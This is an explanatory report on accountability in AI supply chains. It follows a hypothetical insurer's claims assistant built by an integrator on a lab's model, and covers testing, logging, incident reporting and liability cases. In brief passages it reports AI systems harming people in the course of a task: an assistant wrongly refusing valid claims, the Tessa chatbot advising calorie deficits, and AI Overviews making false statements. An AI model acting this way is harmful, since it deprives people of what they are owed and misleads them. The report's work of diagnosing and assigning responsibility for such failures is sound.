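A prompt can alter a model's decisions without retraining. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with 50 descriptions of people, covering characteristics such as religion, disability and political opinion. They put the description either in the system prompt ("You are talking to...") or in the user's message ("I am..."). The models then described other groups and ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, including organ transplants and disaster relief.

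The negativity of the models' language about a group varied more with the user's described identity when the description was in the system prompt than when the user gave it. The effect was largest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and practically absent in GPT-4o mini. Rankings also changed. Given the same four cases in the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked case C second when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and case B second when the user mentioned being Black.

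The system prompts also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the users' messages did not, so some of the difference may come from that instruction rather than from putting the identity in the system prompt. This hardly matters to an insurer, because an integrator might do both to make letters feel more personal. If the integrator's software copies a policyholder's age or medical history into the system prompt, the insurer should run the same claims with those details changed and see whether the decisions change.

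Neumann and colleagues also point out that each firm in the chain usually sees only its own instructions. The lab can add instructions that neither the integrator nor the insurer can read. If the assistant treats one group worse, the integrator may not be able to tell whether the cause is its own prompt, the lab's, or the combination of the two.

### When the lab replaces the model

A finished application can also behave differently when its underlying model changes. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes Tursio, a business search product whose prompts passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, 98% of the tests passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. A buyer who looked only at general benchmarks would have expected these newer models to improve the product.

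Average scores can hide such failures. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates could raise overall accuracy while making some answers worse, and that no single measure, such as the model's confidence, reliably predicted which ones. A firm therefore has to rerun its own cases to find the answers that got worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports more of them when the prompt took the model through several fixed steps, possibly because a change at one step can alter the final result. A claims assistant that works through a checklist could have the same weakness.

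Many developers don't run such tests. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public GitHub code for changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the lab had shut the old model down, and only 4.5% of the developers' notes mentioned a test suite. Moving a project built on a fine-tuned model took a median of 693 new lines of code, compared with six for a project that used only prompts. Public code includes hobby and abandoned projects, so firms with paying clients may do better. Some developers learned of a shutdown from an error message, and Kim warns that the lab's email about a shutdown may go to a contractor who created the account.

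Some of the failures looked like answers from a model. When its model was missing, one application for identifying dog breeds reported a golden retriever every time. An insurer's software could similarly turn a failed request to the model into a letter asking for more documents. The policyholder would blame the AI, although no model had read the claim.

Labs publish release notes, but *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that they rarely disclose what got worse. It proposes giving each application its own tests, grouped by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and blocking an update after a poor result until someone reviews it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends staying on one exact model version where the lab allows it, so that the firm chooses when to switch.

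The firm should keep the tests on its own systems, because a provider can close the platform that hosts them. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could build and run tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

### Adding one layer at a time

The simplest way to find out what each part of the assistant does is to rebuild it in stages from the lab's original model and run the same claims through it at each stage.

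1. Give the original model each claim, the relevant policy wording and a plain one-line instruction to decide whether the policy covers it.
2. Replace the plain instruction with the integrator's system prompt.
3. Replace the hand-picked policy wording with the assistant's own search of the insurer's documents.
4. Connect the tools, using a copy of the claims database so that no test can close a real claim.
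5. Swap the original model for the fine-tuned one.

Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 8 of 1,000 valid claims at the first stage, then 10, 11, 43 and 45 at later stages. The jump to 43 comes when the tools are added, so the integrator should first check whether the assistant is misreading a database field. If the count had been 43 from the start, the likely cause would be the original model, although the test claims could also be the problem.

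The order of the stages can mislead the integrator. If a prompt is harmful only with the fine-tuned model, an integrator who follows the list above would attribute the whole effect to the fine-tuning. The integrator should therefore also start from the finished assistant and remove one layer at a time. Together the two passes need eight configurations. Testing every combination of the four layers would take 16, which is practical for a few hundred claims if software can score the results.

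Testers usually need to replace a layer they remove with something neutral. Without any policy wording, the model would have to guess at the cover, and testers could learn nothing about the document search from its errors. Microsoft warns that a fine-tuned model may do badly without the prompt it was trained with, so a poor result without that prompt does not prove that the prompt was restraining a dangerous model. Testers should do the first run with any filters off and the second with them on, since a filter can hide a fault or cause one.

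### What a clean result proves

A test with no failures allows a higher failure rate than many people expect. If the assistant wrongly refuses a share p of valid claims, the chance that it gets 1,000 independent claims right is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. But a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million conversations. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so the insurer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring it down to one in 10,000.

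The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the claims the assistant will meet. A tester who words each of 50 claims in 20 ways can run 1,000 trials. But if the assistant treats every version of a claim alike, these amount to only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is 5.8%. Running one claim 1,000 times measures only how the assistant handles that claim.

The result is weaker still if the software scoring the answers misses some wrongful refusals. If it detects only 80% of them, a test of 1,000 claims that finds none leaves an upper bound of nearly 0.4% on their rate. A second fine-tuning run on the same letters may also produce an assistant with a different error rate, as the varying scores across Fraser and colleagues' random seeds suggest.

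Two stages are easier to compare if both are tested on the same claims. Suppose wrongful refusals rise from 10 in 1,000 to 20 after a change to the prompt. A gap that large could plausibly be luck if the stages used separate samples, but if they used the same claims, the insurer can look at the ones whose result changed. If 12 went from paid to refused and two went the other way, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 80 tests.

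### Replaying an incident

After a real wrongful refusal, the firms can apply the same method to that claim. They need the text the model received, the documents and database records it retrieved, and the versions of the model and prompt in use that day. They repeatedly run the full assistant on the claim, then replace one layer at a time.

Suppose the assistant refuses the claim in 18 of 20 runs. It still refuses in 17 of 20 with a neutral prompt, but in only one of 20 when the original model replaces the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuning is then almost certainly part of the cause. The integrator could remove from the training data the letters that apply a dropped rule, train again and see whether the refusals stop.

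This test identifies the layer responsible for the misbehaviour, but it may not identify the responsible firm. The integrator ran the training and the insurer supplied the letters, so each could still blame the other. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning might also break the causal link between the harm and the lab that made the original model.

The result is harder to use when the layers interact. If replacing either the prompt or the fine-tuned model stops the refusals, both layers were needed to cause them. An insurer that wrote the prompt and an integrator that did the training could then each truthfully show that the system worked without the other's contribution. Dubiński and colleagues' experiment had this kind of interaction, because its Python-style prompt was an ordinary formatting instruction that became harmful when combined with particular training data.

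Randomness makes rare faults hard to reproduce. If an assistant wrongly refuses a certain claim 5% of the time, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it will handle the claim correctly in all of 20 replays. The firms would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the refusal at least once. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero makes its output less random, but it also changes the system under investigation, and Kim notes that some newer models allow only the default temperature.

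Retiring a model can end the inquiry, because every request to it fails after the shutdown date. Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own service in October 2025, so outside researchers can no longer repeat Neumann and colleagues' most striking result there. Kim reports that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, so the test could be repeated if Anthropic agreed to run it. With OpenAI, the retraining step can be repeated only until 6 January 2027, the last day its remaining fine-tuning customers can start new jobs.

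Shortly before each shutdown, the firms can replay a fixed set of claims at every stage and store the answers. The records would show how each layer had behaved on similar claims, but would not explain a refusal discovered later.

### Who can run the tests

No single firm in the insurer's case holds everything needed to test what the customisation changed. The table assumes that the integrator has the account with the lab and that the contract does not give the insurer extra access.

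| Test | What it requires | Who usually has it | Who usually lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model on real claims | Access to the model, and claims with agreed answers | Integrator, if the insurer shares the claims | Lab, which has no agreed answers |
| With and without the system prompt | Every version of the prompt | Integrator | Insurer |
| With and without documents and tools | The policy manual as it stood, and a copy of the database | Insurer | Lab, and the integrator once the project ends |
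| With and without fine-tuning | The tuned model, its original and the training examples | Integrator | Insurer, which has the letters but not the tuned model |
| Earlier stages of the fine-tuning | Intermediate versions of the model | Lab | Integrator and insurer, on a closed service |
| Effect of the lab's hidden instructions | The text of those instructions | Lab | Everyone else |
| Replay on a retired model | The stored weights | Lab, if it kept them | Everyone else |

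The integrator can run most of the useful tests, but is also the firm most likely to find that the mistake was its own. An insurer that wants an independent answer needs the same access it would need to take over the integrator's work. The lab could run several tests that nobody else can, but its standard terms do not require it to investigate a customer's wrongful refusals.

Policyholders are in the weakest position. They could pay for access to the original model and ask it about their claim, but without the prompt, the insurer's documents and the fine-tuned weights, they would learn very little about why the assistant refused.

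## Watching the system in use and reporting problems

The firms can replay a wrongful refusal only if one of them kept a record of what the assistant read and wrote that day. If a policyholder complains months later, the firm that receives the complaint may never have had a record, and the firm that did may have deleted it.

### What each firm can see

The table covers the case where the integrator runs the assistant on its own account and the contract gives the insurer no extra access. The cloud host's column applies only if the integrator buys the model through a cloud host.

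| | Lab | Cloud host | Integrator | Client firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | All of them on a direct sale, usually none through a host | All of them pass through its servers | All, if it logs them | Its own staff's requests, but often not the system prompt |
| Outputs | Same as for prompts | Same as for prompts | All, if it logs them | Whatever reaches its staff and customers |
| Tool actions | On a direct sale, the model's request and any reply sent back to it | Same, for models it runs | All, if it logs them | The resulting changes in its own database |
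| Fine-tuning data | Only if it runs the training | Only if it runs the training | All of it | The letters it supplied, but perhaps not the final selection |
| Complaints | Only if someone forwards them | Only if someone forwards them | Only if the client firm forwards them | Those that customers make |
| Real-world results | None | None | Whatever the client firm shares | Refusals that it later reverses, but not customers who gave up |

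A lab could have the full text of a wrongful refusal and not recognise the error, because it doesn't know the insurer's usual practice or that a claims handler later reversed the decision. The insurer knows about the reversal but may not have the prompt. The integrator could match the reversal to the prompt, but only if it still works on the project and the insurer passes the complaint on.

Complaints also reveal only a small part of the problem. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that people with plans bought through HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of refused in-network claims in 2023. Many of those refusals were presumably correct, but a low number of complaints is little evidence that an insurer's assistant works, so the insurer still needs to recheck live decisions.

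### How retention settings change the view

The labs' entries in the table depend heavily on data retention, or how long a company stores what customers send and receive. Under the terms it published in 2025, OpenAI could keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic normally deleted them within 30 days, but could keep material its systems had flagged as a breach of policy for up to two years. Both labs revise these terms often, so an integrator should check those that apply to its account.

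Customers with sensitive data can ask the lab to approve zero data retention. Automated checks can still run while the lab's computers process each claim, but its staff have no text to review afterwards. Anthropic kept the results of its safety checks even for these customers. OpenAI also made exceptions for features that depend on stored data, such as fine-tuning, which kept customers' files until the customer deleted them.

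Buying a model through a cloud host changes where records of its use are kept. In 2025 Microsoft could store prompts and answers for up to 30 days to monitor abuse of OpenAI's models on its platform, but approved customers could switch off both this storage and human review. Amazon's Bedrock did not store prompts or answers by default or pass them to the model's maker, although customers could choose to keep logs in their own accounts. Anthropic's "Covered Models" are an exception, because Anthropic may review their traffic.

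None of these periods suits an insurance dispute. American health insurers must generally give people 180 days to appeal a refusal, but a lab's 30-day copy will be gone well before then. The AI Act will require professional users of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but the claims assistant is probably not high-risk. The integrator and the insurer should agree to keep their own logs until the appeal period ends, and to preserve the relevant ones as soon as a complaint arrives. If the logs are in the integrator's cloud account, the insurer also needs a right to copy them before the project ends.

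### The accountability horizon

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see along its supply chain. A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but may know nothing about the connections further away. Even when it knows who the other companies are, it has incomplete information about what they do.

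This weakens risk assessment, which requires knowing both how one firm made the model and how another uses it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no firm knows enough about both. They add that a firm can't tell which records to keep if it doesn't know who may later demand an explanation. Monitoring for misuse and checking customers' identities and purposes would help, but a supplier would still see only a step or two further along the supply chain.

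The argument is conceptual and fits long supply chains best. The insurer, the integrator and the lab can all identify one another, but they lack the information they need to interpret the data they hold, which a list of suppliers would not provide.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why a regulated firm may not know about a risk that its suppliers built in. The supplier may keep the risk confidential, may be unaware of it, or may have created it only in combination with another supplier's work. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but have regulation recognise the suppliers' contributions. Microsoft funded the research, although this recommendation could add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

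Risks that arise from interactions between components are the hardest for a client to find. Hopkins and colleagues define a "hidden interaction" as one between components too far up the chain for a firm to see. For example, the insurer might buy a separate tool to double-check the assistant's refusals without knowing that both products run on the same lab's model. Both could misread a medical term in the same way, and the insurer would take their agreement as confirmation.

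A limited view of the system also gives firms an excuse. A machine-learning engineer interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined a developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component." The analogy doesn't show how often firms use this defence, but an integrator that disclaims the lab's model in its contract is already prepared to use it.

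### What the mapping studies measured

The largest attempt to see past these limits is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers searched Google for public documents about 36 model providers and used a language model to extract the relationships between the organisations named in them. More than 13,000 documents, covering November 2022 to October 2026, produced a network of about 9,700 organisations. Removing rarely mentioned names left 4,520 organisations with about 37,000 links between them.

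Among companies in the network, the best-connected 10% hold about 80% of the relationships overall and 85% of those concerning AI models. Concentration has generally risen since late 2023, even as more companies joined. These figures count relationships rather than sales, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

The researchers checked the language model's work by comparing 50 random relationships with the original documents. They confirmed 45 in full, could not check four because the sources were unavailable, and found one established deal that the model had recorded as proposed. The extraction seems reliable, but it can't add what the documents leave out. About 80% of the links, counted month by month, rest on a single document. The search was in English, missed private deals and covered the big model providers best.

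An insurer that hired a small integrator without announcing it would probably never appear on the network map. Some of the recorded links suggest there may be many such clients. In one, IBM rents OpenAI's models when its clients' applications need a larger model, and OpenAI may not know who those clients are. The map also can't show whether a complaint is ever passed back from customer to supplier. Any map soon goes out of date because companies change suppliers and move systems between hosts, which *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) counts among the main obstacles to auditing these chains.

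### The upgrade to the Tessa chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered to people at risk of an eating disorder. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St Louis designed it, and a company called Cass operated it. It originally picked its replies from prewritten text, so it could not invent advice. In a trial with 700 women, those who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape than those who did not.

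In spring 2023 NEDA decided to close its human-staffed helpline, which drew public attention to the chatbot, Tessa. In late May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, posted on Instagram that Tessa had advised her to count calories and aim for a large daily deficit. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

The two organisations then gave NPR conflicting accounts. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said a systems upgrade the year before had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had never told the charity about the change, and that the charity would not have approved it.

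Outsiders cannot tell who was right without seeing the contract. On either account, Maxwell used a different product from the one tested in the trial. Cass knew that the software had changed and could have read the conversations, while NEDA knew what harmful advice looked like but, by Thompson's account, did not know that Tessa could now generate it. A contract requiring Cass to get written approval for the upgrade would have settled the dispute, and reviewing a few dozen conversations after the change might have uncovered the advice before a user did.

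### Claude in the Pentagon's software

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a question about how a client was using its model, Claude. The US military could use Claude on its classified systems through Amazon's cloud for top-secret work and through Palantir, which builds data software for governments. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that no other model was available on those systems in February 2026. Anthropic allowed many military uses but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

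In January American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid. Albergotti (2026), in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, reports that an Anthropic official discussed the operation with a senior Palantir executive at a regular meeting between the companies. The executive took this as a sign that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a retired general, Jack Shanahan, as saying that Anthropic had questioned Palantir after seeing an image of Claude running alongside Maven, Palantir's military intelligence platform.

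Anthropic called the account of the exchange false and told Fortune (2026) that it had not raised concerns with any industry partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Whichever version is right, nobody has publicly shown that the raid broke Anthropic's rules.

The dispute then moved from one operation to the contract. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful use, and officials told Axios that the military could not negotiate individual uses with Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of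 War* records that the Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's blacklisting in two courts, with opposite results so far. In August a federal judge in California blocked one version of it. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other version, which rests on a different statute. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had good grounds to see a security risk in the integration of Claude into its systems "by the Department or its contractors". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

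The lawsuits also showed how little a lab may see or control once an intermediary has installed its model on a closed network. In April Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no visibility into Claude there and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic had reason to stress this, because the Pentagon feared that the company might interfere with military operations. But if this is accurate, Anthropic could learn of a breach only from the Pentagon, the press or Palantir, which had its own relationship with the Pentagon to protect.

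Anthropic might not have learned much from full access to Claude's traffic either. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a customised application. Anthropic would not have seen the rest, including what the software did with Claude's answers.

Anthropic enforced its rules more successfully before a sale. Albergotti notes that in 2025 the company turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement because it would not make exceptions for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens. A lab can withhold a model from a buyer that rejects its terms, although the Pentagon's response shows that a powerful client can retaliate.

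Palantir was left to do the technical work of removing Claude. Maven contained multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March that its products would probably work with other models in future (Bloomberg Government, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026).

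An ordinary integrator's position differs because its lab usually runs the model itself and can suspend the account, and because the insurer cannot blacklist a lab. But if the integrator bought Claude through a host that passed no data to Anthropic, Anthropic would also depend on others to tell it that refusals were going out without human review.

### Who must report an incident, and by when

European law creates several reporting duties, each with its own trigger. The table lists those most likely to matter to the insurer and its suppliers. The duties for high-risk systems take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

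| Who tells whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Client firm to integrator | Whatever their contract lists | Whatever their contract sets |
| Integrator to lab | Usually nothing, if the answer was merely wrong | None |
| Supplier that processes personal data to client firm | Personal data breach, under the EU's data protection law (GDPR) | Without undue delay |
| Client firm to data protection authority | The same breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of it |
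| Insurer to financial supervisor | Major technology incident, under DORA | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after learning of it |
| Deployer to system provider, then to the authority | Serious incident with a high-risk system, under the AI Act | Immediately |
| System provider to national authority | Serious incident with a high-risk system, under the AI Act | 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for the most widespread harm |
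| Lab to the Commission's AI Office | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk, under the AI Act | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice) |

A thousand wrongful refusals might trigger no legal duty to report them. The assistant is probably not high-risk, and nobody has stolen or lost personal data. DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's systems, which may not cover misjudged claims by an assistant that is running normally. If a patient died after being refused treatment, the lab might have to report a serious incident involving its model, but only if it learned of the death.

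American rules leave a similar gap. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but wrongly refused insurance claims clearly do not qualify, because the term covers events such as a death caused by losing control of a model.

### Where a complaint stops

Suppose a policyholder complains that the assistant refused to pay for a scan her policy covers. A handler at the insurer reopens the file, pays the claim and marks the complaint as resolved. The handler has done the job properly, but has no reason to ask whether the assistant is refusing other people's scans. The complaint form may also have no field for recording that an AI was involved.

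*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm. Recourse stops it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it and prevention keeps it from happening. The policyholder has received repair. Prevention requires the complaint to reach someone who can change the assistant, in this case the integrator.

The contract could require the insurer to send the integrator every reversed refusal within a week, with the claim number and the reason, and require the integrator to preserve the logs and check for similar refusals. Ten reversals about scans in one week would then look like a fault in the assistant rather than ten unrelated mistakes.

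The complaint will usually go no further than the integrator. If editing the prompt fixes the refusals, the integrator has little reason to tell the lab, even if the underlying model misreads medical language in a way that affects other clients. The abuse reports that OpenAI requires from some government agencies would not cover wrongful refusals.

An honest report could also hurt the integrator. If the assistant had been sending refusals straight to policyholders, the integrator would have to admit breaching Anthropic's usage policy, and Anthropic could suspend its account. Labs would probably hear of more faults if they promised not to suspend customers who promptly reported and corrected a problem. Aviation regulators have long offered pilots some protection of this kind for reporting safety problems.

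### More monitoring by labs, or more confidentiality

The best argument for letting labs see more is that they serve so many clients. If a model misreads the same medical term for twenty insurers, each insurer sees a few odd refusals, and only the lab could notice the pattern. The concentration that Cen and colleagues found makes monitoring by labs more valuable, since a few labs could monitor a large share of all systems. Labs already catch some deliberate misuse. Anthropic, for example, says it has shut down Chinese state-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude.

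Clients have good reasons to resist letting a lab store their data. Claim files contain medical histories that people gave to their insurer, not to an AI company, and stored data can end up in somebody else's lawsuit. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would normally have deleted, in a copyright suit brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers. The order lasted until September and did not cover API customers with zero data retention, so an insurer that had arranged this kept its policyholders' data out of the dispute.

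Integrators also have a commercial worry, because the labs now own or part-own service firms that compete with them. A lab that reviewed an integrator's prompts for safety would be reading the work of a firm that competes with its own consultants. The lab could promise to keep its safety staff separate from its sales staff, but the integrator could not easily check that it had done so.

More monitoring by the lab would also help the insurer less than it would help against hackers. A request to write malicious code often looks suspicious by itself, but a reader who doesn't know the policy can't tell a wrongly refused claim from any other refused claim. The insurer would probably gain more by paying its own staff to recheck refusals than by giving the lab a year of claim files.

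The lab needs evidence from the insurer of faults that may affect other clients. The insurer or the integrator could remove names and other identifying details from a reversed refusal and send it to the lab with an explanation of the mistake. If twenty insurers did this, the lab could find the misread medical term without storing everyone's claims. This would require the lab to accept and read the reports, which labs don't promise to do in their standard terms.

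## Which firms a harmed outsider can sue

A policyholder whose complaint fails can go to court, and the insurer is the obvious firm to sue. Because she has a contract with the insurer, she mainly has to prove that her policy covered the treatment. She does not need to show which part of the assistant caused the refusal.

She has no contract with the integrator or the lab, so she needs another legal basis to sue either, and her chances depend largely on what she lost. Courts in many countries let people sue a stranger whose carelessness injured them, but are reluctant to allow such claims for purely financial losses. She may therefore have no claim against the integrator or the lab if the refusal cost her only the price of a scan, but she has a better chance if she went without the scan and her illness got worse.

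### The firm that faces the customer

Even the insurer may owe less than a policyholder expects. In the United States, the federal law on employee benefits generally limits people insured through a private employer to recovering the benefit their plan refused. In 2004 the Supreme Court relied on that law to stop two patients from suing under Texas law over injuries they blamed on refusals of care. Patients' families later sued UnitedHealth over an algorithm they say cut off care too early. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue.

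The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days, but the airline did not allow applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

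The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made carelessly, and a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another, even though the chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy.

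Business Law Today points out that the Air Canada ruling was not a court decision, and other tribunals are free to disagree. The airline also defended itself poorly. It relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company with a clear disclaimer might do better. It told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision mentions no supplier.

A German court has since applied different law to hold a company responsible for its AI's false statements. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, described a publisher as known for dishonest business practices. The summaries had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google not to repeat most of the false claims about the publisher and a related company (LG München I (2026)).

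Search engines in Germany normally have to act only once someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because they point to pages that other people wrote. The Munich court held that an AI Overview is different because Google's AI had organised the answer in its own words and linked the publishers to companies that none of the cited pages connected with them. Google could have compared the summary with those pages without contacting the people who wrote them. The court also noted that the publishers could not have sued those writers, who had never made the false claims. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, regards the error as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual.

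The ruling is an interim injunction and awards no damages. Under German law, a court can order someone to stop a violation without finding fault, but damages usually require fault. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

Google had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, and the court reasoned that nobody else could influence the service or its algorithms. In the insurer's case, three firms share that influence. German law can also hold someone responsible if they knowingly contributed to a violation and had the legal power to prevent it. This might include an integrator.

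The Canadian tribunal and the Munich court did not decide how a client firm and its supplier should share the cost, because neither case involved a separate supplier.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American software company, for discrimination, but he did not sue the client firms that used its hiring platform. According to Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform, and every employer turned him down, often within minutes. One rejection arrived at 1:55 in the morning (Golden, 2024).

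US laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims that Workday's tools disadvantaged protected groups, regardless of intent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants, and that its software took part in decisions instead of mechanically applying the employers' criteria. Lin warned that treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted in Golden).

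The weak point of this theory is control, because someone who acts through an agent normally has the right to control what the agent does, but an employer cannot see how Workday's software ranks people. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. The employer can turn a feature off, change its settings, audit the results or overrule a recommendation. Chang would not treat a vendor as an agent if it only supplied a database and did not score anyone.

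Workday also challenged the age claims in January 2026 by arguing that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from unintended disadvantage. Two federal appeals courts share that view, according to HR Dive. Lin disagreed, and in June she largely refused to dismiss the amended claims (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*).

The court will next decide whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group for the age claims, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes filings of 10 November in which the company asks Lin to break up that group and refuse wider ones. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says the applicants describe the same results at 112 employers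 that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday was the employers' agent or whether its tools discriminated.

Workday also argues that each customer chooses which features to use and how to set them, so the applicants' cases differ too much to try together. Integrators could make the same argument more strongly, since they build a different system for each client. Customisation may therefore make it harder for outsiders to share the cost of a lawsuit, even if it makes the integrator's role easier to identify.

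An integrator that builds a hiring assistant has good reason to follow this case. The insurer's integrator faces a less direct risk, because Mobley's claim depends on the words "any agent" in employment law, and a policyholder would need a similar provision in insurance law. Under ordinary agency law, an agent is liable for its own wrongs but not for its principal's contractual promises. A lab that only supplied the general model would be even harder to describe as an agent, because no employer or insurer had asked it to judge anyone.

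### Sellers and firms that lend their name

An intermediary can face product liability even if it is nobody's agent. In most American states, a business that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes, even if another company made the product and the seller was careful. The seller can press the manufacturer to make safer goods, and it may be the only firm the injured person can find. Some states, including Texas, protect sellers that merely pass a product on, but Texas removes the protection if the seller altered the product and the alteration caused the harm. An integrator could therefore lose the protection, while a reseller that only adds model access to its invoices might keep it.

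Courts have disagreed about the liability of firms that help make a sale without clearly being the seller. Angela Bolger bought a laptop battery from an outside merchant on Amazon, and it exploded and burned her. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it in Amazon packaging. The following year another California appeals court allowed a claim against Amazon over a hoverboard that the merchant, not Amazon, had shipped.

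The Texas Supreme Court took the opposite view in 2021, after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon had stored and shipped the remote, but the court held that Amazon was not a seller because the merchant had kept legal title until the sale. In a third case, a federal appeals court held Amazon liable under Pennsylvania law for a dog collar that broke and blinded a woman in one eye. The full court withdrew that decision, and the parties settled in 2020 before Pennsylvania's Supreme Court could rule.

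A court that applied the title test literally might find that an AI model has no seller, because labs keep their models and sell access, and no firm in the chain transfers title. California's approach, which looks at what the intermediary did, fits a cloud host quite well because the host takes the payment, runs the model and decides which models to offer. However, American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, and online access to a model looks even more like a service than a downloaded program does.

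Under the American apparent manufacturer doctrine, a firm that sells a product as its own can be liable as if it had made it. The EU has a similar rule. In 2022 its Court of Justice considered a coffee machine that had caught fire in Finland. A Philips subsidiary had made the machine, but the court held that letting the Philips trademark appear on it was enough to make the parent company liable as a producer. Article 25 of the AI Act applies the same idea to regulatory duties.

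An insurer that launches the claims assistant under its own name could therefore face claims as its maker, even if its staff never worked on the prompt. Branding may also matter to the labs, which now lend their names to service firms such as Ode with Anthropic. A supplier's company name is not a trademark on the assistant itself, but if the policyholder saw the lab's brand on her screen, she could argue that the lab had presented the whole system as its own.

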